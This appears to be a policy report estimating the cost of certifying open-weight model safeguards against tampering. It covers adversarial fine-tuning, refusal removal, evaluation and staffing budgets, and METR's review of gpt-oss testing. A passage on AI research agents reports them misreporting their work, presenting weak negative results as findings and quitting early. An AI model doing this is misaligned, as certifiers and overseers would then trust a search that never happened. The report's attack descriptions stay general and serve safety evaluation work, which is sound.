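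The team worked on a near-final version of the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It began with anti-refusal training, which needed only mild adjustment of the settings to cut refusals to nearly zero while leaving general ability intact. For biology, it then trained the model to answer specialist questions while using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, with a command line and a browser.

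The biology training raised scores on many tests. On OpenAI's own four tests, the trained model beat o3 by one point on one and scored worse on the other three. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data for that weakness. Having several copies of the model answer separately and taking the most common answer brought no further improvement.

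The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level puzzles slightly, but by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, where the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero unless the testers supplied hints. The team tried three other ways of improving the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues' explanation for the difference between the two subjects bears directly on cost. They attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser rarely helped. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, in areas where OpenAI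 had already trained it extensively before the study.

On this evidence, the cheap part of the attack did most of the damage, and a certifier might reasonably ask whether the expensive part is worth paying for. One model is not enough to settle that. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily with reinforcement learning, and a university's model with less of that training might gain more from the expensive part. The team also admits that it used little data and simple tools, so a real attacker might have done better. The study is also more than a year old, and stronger models may respond differently to the same attack.

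### What a deep run might cost

The seven-figure budget is only an assumption, so a certifier needs another way to estimate the cost of a deep campaign. The calculation below uses invented but plausible inputs.

In reinforcement learning, the certifier pays for generating the model's attempts as well as for training on them. A run of 500 steps, with 1,000 attempts per step and 20,000 tokens per attempt, would use 10 billion tokens. Each token takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it. Utilisation is much lower than in ordinary training because models generate one token at a time and the processors often wait for a browser or another program to respond. At 5% utilisation, one run would take about 2,300 GPU-hours on gpt-oss-120b and cost $10,000. It would cost $65,000 on the 1-trillion-parameter model and $210,000 on Kimi K3.

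The certifier would need several runs. It would want to train separately for biology and cybersecurity, and some runs would fail because of bad settings or faulty scoring. Ten runs, five for each subject, would cost about $103,000 for gpt-oss-120b, $646,000 for the 1-trillion-parameter model and $2.1 million for Kimi K3.

All of these figures could be several times too high or too low. Doubling the length of the attempts doubles the cost, and a task that takes the model hours could need far more than 20,000 tokens. The ratios between models are more reliable. A budget of $1 million would pay for 97 of these runs on gpt-oss-120b but fewer than five on Kimi K3, so the same budget may fund a very determined attack on one model and only a few experiments on another.

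These prices also apply only if the certifier already has software as good as OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues used the company's most effective internal reinforcement learning techniques. An outside certifier would have to build or borrow something comparable, or run a weaker attack and say so in the certificate.

### Testing the models that the attacks produce

Hossain and colleagues tested their tampered models cheaply, grading harmful answers automatically and measuring general ability on a sample of 560 questions. Such tests can show that a model has stopped refusing, but not whether it could break into a network.

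Tests of that kind give the model tools and let it work for a long time. The most useful public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which gives a model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That limit now looks low. When AISI allowed much longer attempts, around 8% of tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. A certifier that stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model's ability.

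In tests on two simulated networks, AISI found that increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular skill to get this improvement. Elsewhere AISI describes the pattern as roughly logarithmic, so each doubling adds about the same amount to the success rate. Each further gain of the same size therefore costs the certifier about twice as much as the last, and there is no obvious place to stop. A certificate would have to state how many tokens the tester allowed per attempt, along with the fine-tuning budget.

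The number of attempts also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. They thought this would deter people attacking live systems, who have to avoid notice. It would be much less of an obstacle for someone privately searching published code for weaknesses.

Individual attempts are fairly cheap. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average, and always less than $60. If the same average applied to all 70 tasks with five attempts each, testing one model would cost about $3,500.

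Attempts on a simulated network cost more. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI's figure of roughly $85 for 100 million tokens with Anthropic's Opus models. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* gives a cost of about $80 for Opus 4.6's best attempt, which took around ten hours. TechInformed reports that the British and American governments' test of Kimi K3 used ten attempts. At $85 each, ten attempts would cost about $850.

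Some estimates are much higher. One put a single attempt by Anthropic's Mythos Preview at $12,500. Crosley points out that this estimate charges all 100 million tokens at the price for text the model writes, which is five times the price for text it reads. Models working on long tasks mostly reread text already in their context. Bowley says Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so a Mythos attempt that used tokens the way Opus 4.6 does would cost about $400.

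Commercial prices may understate a certifier's costs, however. A company that sells access to a model spreads the cost of its processors over many customers. Nobody sells access to the certifier's tampered model, so the certifier has to run it alone. Kimi K3's weights, compressed to about half a byte per parameter, take up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 processors could hold them, and would cost $76 an hour at Nebius' price of $9.50 per GPU-hour. One ten-hour attempt on an otherwise idle server would cost $760, about nine times the figure for Opus. If the server could run ten attempts at once without slowing down, each would cost $76.

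### Putting the computing bill together

A certifier can't afford to run the long tests on every model from a sweep. At $3,500 each, 360 models would cost $1.26 million to evaluate, almost ten times the cost of the training that produced them in the 1-trillion-parameter example. The sensible approach is to screen all of them with cheap automatic tests and run the full set of tests only on the few that look most dangerous. Fully testing five models would cost about $22,000 at the commercial prices above, covering both the short tasks and the simulated network. However, this approach could miss a model that does badly on the screening test and well on long tasks.

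The next table adds up the computing bill for a certifier that runs the full sweep, pays for half an hour of start-up per run, and then does ten deep runs.

| Model | Sweep | Start-up | Ten deep runs | Evaluation of five finalists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | $29,000 | $2,000 | $141,000 | $22,000 | $194,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $21,000 | $19,000 | $103,000 | $22,000 | $165,000 |
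| 1-trillion-parameter model | $131,000 | $162,000 | $646,000 | $22,000 | $961,000 |
| Kimi K3 | $425,000 | $454,000 | $2.1 million | $22,000 | $3.0 million |

The deep runs make up most of every total, and their cost estimates have the weakest evidence. The evaluation column is probably too low for Kimi K3, because of the cost of running it privately. It is too high for the smallest model, which would fail the easier tasks and would not need to be tested on the harder ones. Depending on rental prices alone, the total for the 1-trillion-parameter model could range from about $510,000 on a one-year contract to $1.3 million at CoreWeave's rate.

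Few releasers would need every column, since every model in TamperBench would have failed at the stage of short attacks on refusals. Testing becomes expensive only when a releaser claims that its model lacks dangerous knowledge. To certify such a claim against the attacker in OpenAI's study, the certifier would have to spend at least $1 million on GPU time, whatever the model, because that is the attack budget the certificate would specify.

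## Staff, expert evaluation and calendar time

The computing totals in the previous section don't include wages. A full campaign needs a lead, engineers who can train very large models, reinforcement-learning specialists, experts in biology and cybersecurity, evaluation designers and security staff. In a small campaign, one person might do two or three of these jobs.

The lead chooses the attacks, decides when the team has tried hard enough to make a failing attack work, and is responsible for the wording of the certificate. The training engineers get the model running across dozens or hundreds of processors and recover runs that crash. FAR.AI's job advert *Senior Research Engineer* lists some of the skills this takes, including training across several machines at once and managing the software that allocates a cluster's processors. Reinforcement-learning specialists build the tasks and scoring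 rules for the deep runs. A careless scoring rule can waste a run costing tens of thousands of dollars, because the model learns to collect points without getting better at the task.

Evaluation designers choose the tests, connect the model to its tools and check for misleading scores. Some of this is slow manual work. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), when models could browse the web during certain biology tests, OpenAI staff blocked a list of websites, ran a classifier to detect cheating and reviewed every flagged attempt by hand. Security staff protect the unreleased weights, the tampered copies and the hazardous test material.

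### What experts and human baselines add

Judging whether fine-tuning has made a model more dangerous takes someone who has done the laboratory work. A higher score could mean that the model now answers questions any biology student could look up, or that it supplies the practical details that amateurs usually get stuck on.

TroubleshootingBench, one of the benchmarks in the gpt-oss tests, gives an idea of how much expert time an evaluation can take. OpenAI asked scientists with relevant doctorates to write out procedures they had personally used in the lab, and to change several steps in any that came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about realistic mistakes and the failed experiments that would result. Other experts reviewed the 52 procedures and 156 questions, and 12 more took the test to provide a human baseline.

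If each procedure and its questions took eight hours to write and three to review, each test-taker spent 20 minutes on every question, and everyone earned $100 an hour, one benchmark would take about 1,200 hours and cost about $120,000. These inputs are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a new expert test could cost nearly as much as the whole computing bill for gpt-oss. A certifier could spread the cost over several campaigns if it kept the questions secret, since a model trained on published questions can score well without being competent in the subject.

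Whether a model counts as better than experts depends on the baseline. On OpenAI's test of practical know-how that rarely gets written down, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. A certifier should announce its baseline before testing starts, or the releaser and its critics will each pick the one that suits them.

Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for cybersecurity. They expected that a professional could solve all five simulated networks and most of the puzzles. An in-house expert sorted the puzzles by difficulty. A measured baseline would have changed little, because every model scored zero on the networks without help. It would be much more useful for a model that solved some of the networks.

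Secure handling limits who can do this work. SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, so an evaluator may hold a dangerous model even if it never does any malicious fine-tuning itself. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advert describes a team of machine-learning researchers, virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts. Recruits need two levels of government clearance, and the higher one typically requires around ten years' residence in the UK. Secrecy also makes results harder to check. Wallace and colleagues sensibly described their training only in general terms and kept the tampered weights private, so outsiders can't repeat the attack.

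### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on its method of adversarial fine-tuning. This is the best public record of how outside checking fits into a release schedule. METR calls the exercise a "methodology review", a term it takes from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body. The Forum says in its report on third-party assessments that they can help confirm safety claims and supplement expertise.

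METR received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a tampered version of o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had tried the method first. METR's reviewers then questioned the paper's authors for an hour. METR assessed the method without running the attacks itself, and it didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could implement within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. The recommendations also had to concern catastrophic risk and either draw out more of the model's dangerous capability or add evaluations. This deadline limited the changes METR could ask for, but it doesn't show how long the original experiments took. OpenAI lists a new test of protocol troubleshooting among its responses to the reviewers. Either a company with its resources can produce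 such a test in just under three weeks, or the work was already under way.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Its table shows that OpenAI implemented eight: five of the seven on drawing out capability, two of the six on additional evaluations and one of the three requests for other information. OpenAI did not implement the only recommendation on mitigations. However, METR also says that the model card credits OpenAI with nine.

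The card's account is slightly different. It counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and says that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. METR may have misread the figure of nine, or it may have counted an urgent recommendation that its own table leaves out because OpenAI only partly addressed it. The two documents' counts also conflict. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five, yet six of the urgent ones must have come from them. OpenAI may have split or relabelled some items. The discrepancy is small, but a certifier would need a single numbered list that both sides accept.

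The review improved the tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark on mistakes in laboratory procedures, overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also added training data closer to that benchmark. But METR could not get clear criteria for when a model has "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it had registered thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but didn't disclose them, and a certifier can't confirm that a model falls below a threshold without knowing what it is.

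METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says this didn't change its conclusions. Even so, a certifier would need a contract that let it publish a failing result without the releaser's approval.

### A staffing budget in person-months

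The table below shows estimated staff costs for three campaigns. In the low case, the certifier tests only refusals, using existing software. The middle case is a full campaign in biology and cybersecurity by a certifier that already has the training software and most of the tests. In the high case, the certifier must also build its own reinforcement-learning system and develop new tests. The person-months are assumptions, while the salaries come from job adverts.

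| Role | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Large-model training engineers | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Reinforcement-learning specialists | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Biology and cyber experts | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Evaluation designers | 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| Security staff | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total person-months | 3 | 25 | 54 |
| Cost per person-month | $15,700 | $21,700 | $42,700 |
| Staff cost | $47,000 | $542,000 | $2.3 million |

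The low case uses the midpoint of the $100,000 to $190,000 salary range in FAR.AI's *Research Engineer* job listing, and the middle case uses the midpoint of its senior range, $150,000 to $250,000. The high case uses the $286,000 to $503,000 range in METR's listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. All three add 30% for employer taxes, pensions and other benefits. The staff cost excludes organisational overhead and payments to outside experts who write questions or take tests.

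The amount of work affects the total much more than the rate of pay does. The high case has 18 times as many person-months as the low case, but each person-month costs less than three times as much. The middle case's 25 person-months would cost $393,000 at the lowest rate of pay and $1.07 million at the highest. The high case probably overstates pay for the biologists and security staff, because METR's range is for engineers.

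A public certifier could pay less. Most offers for the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its job advert. The middle case would cost about $400,000 if pay were £110,000, the middle of the third of the Institute's five pay bands, at an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. The Institute's pension contribution is about 16% of pay at that level, so a 30% allowance leaves room for employer taxes.

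Reviewing a developer's tests costs far less than repeating them. If a review like METR's took three people three weeks, it would cost about $45,000 at the middle rate and $89,000 at METR's rate. An independent campaign on gpt-oss-120b would cost about $707,000, roughly 16 times the lower review estimate. This total includes $542,000 for staff and the $165,000 for computing estimated earlier.

The review is cheap because the developer has already paid for the attacks. If a developer has run none, there are no results to review. A reviewer also can't easily tell from documents whether the developer attacked its own model as hard as it could, which is the main thing a certificate would have to establish.

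An intermediate option is for the developer to make the tampered model and an outsider to test it. SecureBio was the outside tester for gpt-oss, and ran benchmarks, longer biological design tasks and manual attempts to draw out harmful answers. This gives an independent measure of what the tampered model can do, and the outsider doesn't need to know how to train a very large model. The value of the test still depends on how good the developer's attack was.

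### How long a campaign takes

The 25 person-months of work in the middle case would take a team of eight about three months. Evaluators usually get far less time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its closed model Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

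Even 20 business days would be too short for the middle case, unless the certifier had 27 people working on it at once. Before it receives the final weights, the certifier can prepare its software and tests and practise on an earlier model from the same developer, as OpenAI did with o4-mini. It can also attack a near-final version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then check that the released version behaves the same way. But it can't start the long training runs early without a model very close to the final one.

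New open-weight models keep coming out while an evaluation is under way. Paskov and colleagues' study covered 37 model families released over 16 months, or about one every 13 days, and there were probably others outside the study. At that rate, seven families would appear during a three-month campaign. New releases affect the findings as well as the workload. Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss, for example, was that it added little to what existing open models could do. SecureBio compared it with DeepSeek R1, but two stronger models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI had to make the new comparisons itself.

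Running a middle-case campaign for each of those families would require about 58 full-time staff, while a low-case refusal test for each would require only seven. Certifiers could reserve the long campaigns for the few releasers that make stronger claims, but those releasers would have to delay publication for months.

### How much work AI agents could do

Software already does some of the work of a sweep, as TamperBench's search program did. AI agents (models that can write code, run it and act on the results over many hours) could do more, such as repairing failed runs, adapting attack software to a new model and sorting through transcripts.

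In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and further credit for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

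The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them one and two out of six. A second set-up, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, failed similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

Several of the failures would be serious in a certifier. The agents tested ideas on small datasets and presented the negative results as findings, although the tests were too weak to support them. They left more than half of their model credit unspent and finished hours early. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. A safeguard passes certification when testers fail to break it, so an agent that gave up early but reported a thorough search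 would produce the evidence needed to certify a weak safeguard.

Adversarial fine-tuning may suit agents better than open-ended research, because each attack produces a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at well-defined tasks such as improving the training of small models. They also cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but note that this does not appear in GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card.

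If agents halved the work of the training engineers and evaluation designers in the middle case, they would save five person-months, or about $108,000, a fifth of the staff bill. The agents would cost little by comparison. The saving would be smaller if experts had to spend longer checking the output. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because proper grading took experts days.

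Attack work also raises two problems that their experiment didn't test. Agents built on a closed model may refuse to help, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's tests. They would also send details of an unreleased model, and possibly hazardous data, to a company that may compete with the releaser. A certifier could avoid both problems by running an open-weight agent on its own computers, though the quality of the work would be somewhat lower.

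### Which staff are hard to find

The evidence on hiring is mostly indirect, because job adverts list requirements and pay but not how many qualified people apply or how long posts stay empty. Pay also varies too much to be a reliable sign of scarcity. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for an offensive-security researcher eligible for the higher level of government clearance. METR's lowest advertised salary for evaluation staff is more than four times the top of that range.

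Evaluation engineers are probably among the easier staff to recruit. METR requires strong software engineering for its evaluation role but lists an understanding of research only as desirable, and FAR.AI accepts experienced software engineers who are new to AI safety. FAR.AI has also grown, from more than 30 staff in its senior engineer advert to more than 50 in a later *Research Engineer* advert.

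Leads are harder to find. For its *Jailbreaking Lead (Red Team)* post, FAR.AI wants someone who has personally developed a universal or near-universal jailbreak for at least one leading model. Few people are likely to have done that, and the job doesn't even require experience of fine-tuning very large models. METR's research posts pay $250,000 to $450,000, and it says it would consider paying much more to very experienced and exceptional candidates.

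Reinforcement-learning specialists with experience of the largest models are likely to be the scarcest, because few organisations outside the big developers train such models. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hiring from those companies makes it harder to keep evaluations independent. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers. METR has disclosed that some staff on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

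Existing organisations have little spare capacity for certification. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, estimates that the whole evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR says in an advert that its evaluations don't yet run with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require. The AI Security Institute has advertised a post on open-weight models, *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, but its purpose is to develop protections against sexual abuse imagery. A new certifier would therefore have to recruit many of its attackers from developers or existing evaluators, and hiring from evaluators would add no capacity to the field as a whole.

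## Total cost and how much testing is worth buying

The computing and staff estimates combine into three budgets. In a basic screen, the certifier tests only whether a model still refuses harmful requests after short fine-tuning attacks. A broad sweep adds longer attacks that try to restore dangerous knowledge. A deep campaign adds long reinforcement learning runs and brings spending on attacks to at least $1 million, the bottom of the seven-figure range that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. The table shows the cost of each for a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

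| Item | Basic screen | Broad sweep | Deep campaign | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack compute | $20,000 | $313,000 | $1.02 million | Rental price and number of sweep runs sourced; start-up time and deep runs assumed |
| Evaluation compute | $5,000 | $32,000 | $54,000 | Price per attempt sourced; number of models tested assumed |
| Staff | $47,000 | $260,000 | $542,000 | Pay sourced; person-months assumed |
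| Expert data and human baselines | $0 | $62,000 | $120,000 | Size of test sourced; hours and pay assumed |
| Secure facilities and overhead | $19,000 | $104,000 | $217,000 | Assumed, at 40% of staff cost |
| Total | $91,000 | $771,000 | $1.96 million | |
| Range | $70,000–$140,000 | $480,000–$1.4 million | $1.9–6.5 million | |

The broad sweep takes 12 person-months, about half the middle staffing case, because it has no reinforcement learning runs to build and supervise. Its $62,000 expert budget pays experts to take an existing test, while the deep campaign's $120,000 also pays them to write a new one. The low end of each range is for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the high end is for Kimi K3. The high end for the deep campaign also assumes that the certifier has to build its own training system and tests.

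The choice of attacker has the largest effect on the deep total. If "seven figures" means $9 million, the most expensive campaign costs about $12 million. Staffing has the next largest effect, as the 54 person-months in the high case would add about $2.5 million, including overhead. Switching from the lowest to the highest rental price quoted earlier changes the total by less than $900,000. Model size has the largest effect on the cost of the broad sweep, while staff and overhead make up nearly three-quarters of the cost of the basic screen.

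Two attack studies suggest the compute figures could be too low. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours for its published experiments, but preliminary work roughly doubled that. If the same happened in a deep campaign, the total would rise to about $3 million. A real attacker also spends compute on false starts, though, so a certifier could reasonably count them towards the attack budget. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a fine-tuning experiment that used less than $500 of compute on Kimi K2.5, a successor to the trillion-parameter K2. The basic screen budget is only about $56 per run. At $500 per run, the screen would cost about $250,000 in total, although the reported figure may cover several attempts.

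### Stopping at the first failure

A certifier can run the three budgets as stages and stop when the safeguard fails. If *c* is the extra cost of each stage and *f* the chance of failing it, then:

expected cost = *c*₁ + (1 − *f*₁) × *c*₂ + (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × *c*₃

The extra costs are $91,000 for the screen, $680,000 for the sweep and $1.19 million for the deep runs. Suppose 80% of models fail the screen and half of the rest fail the sweep. The expected cost per model is $91,000 + $136,000 + $119,000, or about $346,000. The chances of failure in this example and in the table are invented.

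| Chance of failing the screen | Chance of then failing the sweep | Expected cost | Saving compared with running everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | $155,000 | 92% |
| 80% | 50% | $346,000 | 82% |
| 20% | 50% | $1.11 million | 43% |

These savings estimates assume that a failed stage still costs its full price, so they are somewhat too low. They also assume that the certifier can give its specialists other work when a model fails early, which a small organisation might not be able to do. In the middle example, if 30% of the models that reach the deep runs fail there, only 7 in 100 models pass overall. Total spending, including on the models that fail, is then about $4.9 million per certificate issued.

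The example applies to a claim that the model will keep refusing. If the releaser claims that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, failing the screen doesn't disprove the claim. Every such model would therefore go on to the sweep, and the expected cost would be about $1.36 million.

A second way to stop early is to start with cheap tests on which a bad score is informative, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends. One of its examples is a cybersecurity benchmark that shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw even with that help is unlikely to manage a real attack, so the evaluator may not need a more expensive test. A certifier could remove a model's refusals, test it on easy dangerous tasks, and proceed to the deep runs only if it does well. The risk is missing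 a model that does badly at first but would improve a lot with training.

### Shared tools, model families and retesting

Sharing attack software would save the most where certifiers now have to build it themselves. The high staffing case needs 29 more person-months than the middle one, mainly to build a reinforcement learning system and new tests. At the middle rate of pay, with overhead, the extra work costs about $880,000. If ten campaigns shared it, the cost would be about $88,000 per campaign.

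Testing can be cheap when it needs no training. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an automated search for prompts that get past refusals cost $116, and testing each further model cost $1 to $3. Fine-tuning attacks can't get that cheap, since the certifier has to retrain every model, but agents could lower the cost of developing the attacks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, including the cost of training models. That is $22 an hour, compared with about $136 an hour for a person-month in the middle case. The agents' best method closed 94% of the performance gap on new mathematics data but only 47% on coding, so a certifier would still have to check that an attack developed on one model works on another.

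One drawback of shared tools is that releasers can train their models to pass a known test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a similar risk that poor tampering evaluations will encourage developers to add superficial safeguards. A certifier would therefore need to keep some of its attacks private and pay to develop them.

Developers often release several sizes of a model together. The K2-Horizon family has six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports results on the same 88 chat safety tasks for each one, with 16,458 scored answers per model. A certifier would be wise to reuse its tests in the same way but run them on every model, because results for one model don't reliably hold for another. Hossain and colleagues found that the finished Qwen3 models were generally a little harder to tamper with than their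 raw versions, but the finished Llama-3 models were generally easier.

Attacks carry over between model sizes better than test results do. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), prompts optimised against a 0.5-billion-parameter model also worked on one with 8 billion. Kuo and colleagues tested an attack that needs no fine-tuning and found that 20 randomly chosen settings achieved about two-thirds of the full search's success rate on both 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. A certifier could therefore search thoroughly on the smallest model and try the best settings first on the largest. If they work, the large model fails without a full search, but otherwise the certifier still has to run one before passing the model.

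It also has to retest whenever somebody invents a better attack. Adding one new attack to the broad sweep would take 40 long runs, costing about $33,000 on the 1-trillion-parameter model. With one person-month, overhead and a full evaluation of the worst result, the retest would cost about $67,000. Four retests a year would cost about $800,000 over three years, slightly more than the original sweep. Nobody could withdraw a model that failed a retest, but other releasers would know to stop using its safeguard.

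### How large an attack budget to name

People will go on using copies of an open-weight model for years, so a certificate has to allow for attacks getting cheaper. It also has to allow for the size of the model, since the best evidence on resistance comes from small ones. One proposed rule is a power law:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*N* / *N*₀)^*k*

*C*₀ is the cost of breaking a safeguard on a model with *N*₀ parameters, and *C* is the estimated cost for a model with *N* parameters. The exponent *k* determines how fast the cost grows with size. If *k* is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to break. If *k* is 0.5, it costs about three times as much, and if *k* is 0, the cost stays the same. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of *k* for any safeguard.

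The usual estimates of falling costs come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Hardware performance per dollar has improved about 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together they give a 4.2-fold annual fall. For a break to cost more than $10,000 in three years' time, it would have to cost at least this much today:

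$10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000

$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000

The starting point is the $200 estimate for the attack on the filtered 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows the value of *k* at which a larger model would reach those two prices.

| Model size | *k* needed if costs fall 1.4-fold a year | *k* needed if costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 1 trillion | 1.0 | 1.7 |
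| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The filtered models survived that attack, so the true cost of breaking them is higher by an unknown amount, and the *k* needed is lower. But the rule overstates the effect of size in very large models because it counts total rather than active parameters. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model, yet the same attack needs only about 15 times as much arithmetic, which is equivalent to a *k* of 0.45. On gpt-oss-120b, the attack takes less arithmetic than on the small model, so *k* is negative. For the attack on K3 to cost $27,000, breaking the safeguard would also have to take about nine times as many training steps. Hossain's team saw no sign of greater resistance in larger models, but tested only refusals.

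The rates of decline are also doubtful, at least over a few years, since the rental price of an H100 rose in 2026. The threefold gain from algorithms measures how much cheaper it has become to train a new model to a given standard. An attacker can't change an existing model's design and benefits only from better fine-tuning methods, so 4.2 is probably too high as a steady rate. But a new attack can cut the cost much faster, as happened when reinforcement learning defeated a defence built to resist supervised fine-tuning. The attacker may not need to break the safeguard at all if an equally capable newer model has none.

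Sytsma (2026) models the wider problem in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* and concludes that making a dangerous capability more expensive gives only a limited delay. He suggests using that delay to control the other things an attacker needs to cause harm. A certificate with an expiry date would fit that view better than a permanent one.

The certificate has to state the cost of the largest single attack as well as the total spent. The long runs in the broad sweep cost $293,000 in total but only about $810 each. If one setting works, everyone who learns of it can repeat the attack for about $810, so a pass shows only that attacks of roughly that price, well short of $27,000, failed. A deep run on the same model costs about $65,000. After three years it would cost $24,000 if prices fell 1.4-fold a year, but less than $900 if they fell 4.2-fold a year. To cover an attacker with $1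 million three years from now, the certifier would have to spend $2.7 million on a single attack today at the slower rate and $74 million at the faster one.

No certifier is likely to spend $74 million, so the certificate should be narrower. It could give the date, the GPU-hours of the largest run and of the whole campaign, and the kinds of attack used. *Risk Under Pressure* reports how attack success rises with compute, and a similar curve for fine-tuning would let readers apply their own assumptions about future costs. The certificate should also list the attackers it doesn't cover. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model for gpt-oss excluded, for example, a biology start-up that did major retraining and then released the weights for others to train further.

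### Whether each budget is proportionate

European Union law requires regulators' measures to be proportionate, and Mougan and colleagues turn this principle into a three-step test for AI evaluations. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is equally effective, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. They judge the information by whether the evaluation is realistic, can detect meaningful differences in performance, relates closely to the risk and follows sound measurement practice. The burden includes money, time, staff and interference with the developer's business. Some of the paper's authors work for the EU's AI Office, but the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) says the paper doesn't commit the Office. Certification would have to pass this test only if a regulator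 made it compulsory.

The basic screen is realistic, since attackers do remove refusals this way, but if every model fails, the result doesn't show which is worse. The certifier could get more information for the same money by reporting the cheapest attack that worked and how much ability the model kept. Once one attack has worked, the rest of the screen is hard to justify. $91,000 is small for a company that has spent millions on training, but it may be too much for a small laboratory. Mougan's team would weigh the cost against the developer's size and capacity.

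The broad sweep is suitable for a model with filtered training data, but it is a poor use of money for one protected only by refusals. Necessity is harder to show because nobody knows which of the 360 long runs are redundant. A regulator couldn't prove that it needed them all, nor could a developer prove that half would be enough. Mougan and colleagues accept that methods for such comparisons don't exist yet and that regulators will have to use some judgement.

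The deep campaign is the most burdensome option, because it also requires access to unreleased weights and may delay the release by months. A $45,000 review of the developer's own tests works as well only if the developer attacked its model as hard as an outsider would. The deep campaign is easiest to defend when cheaper tests give unclear results or suggest that a model is close to a dangerous level of capability. In those cases, the EU's precautionary principle favours further testing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Spending nearly $2 million would be hard to justify for a model clearly weaker than others already available.

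### When the safeguard will probably fail

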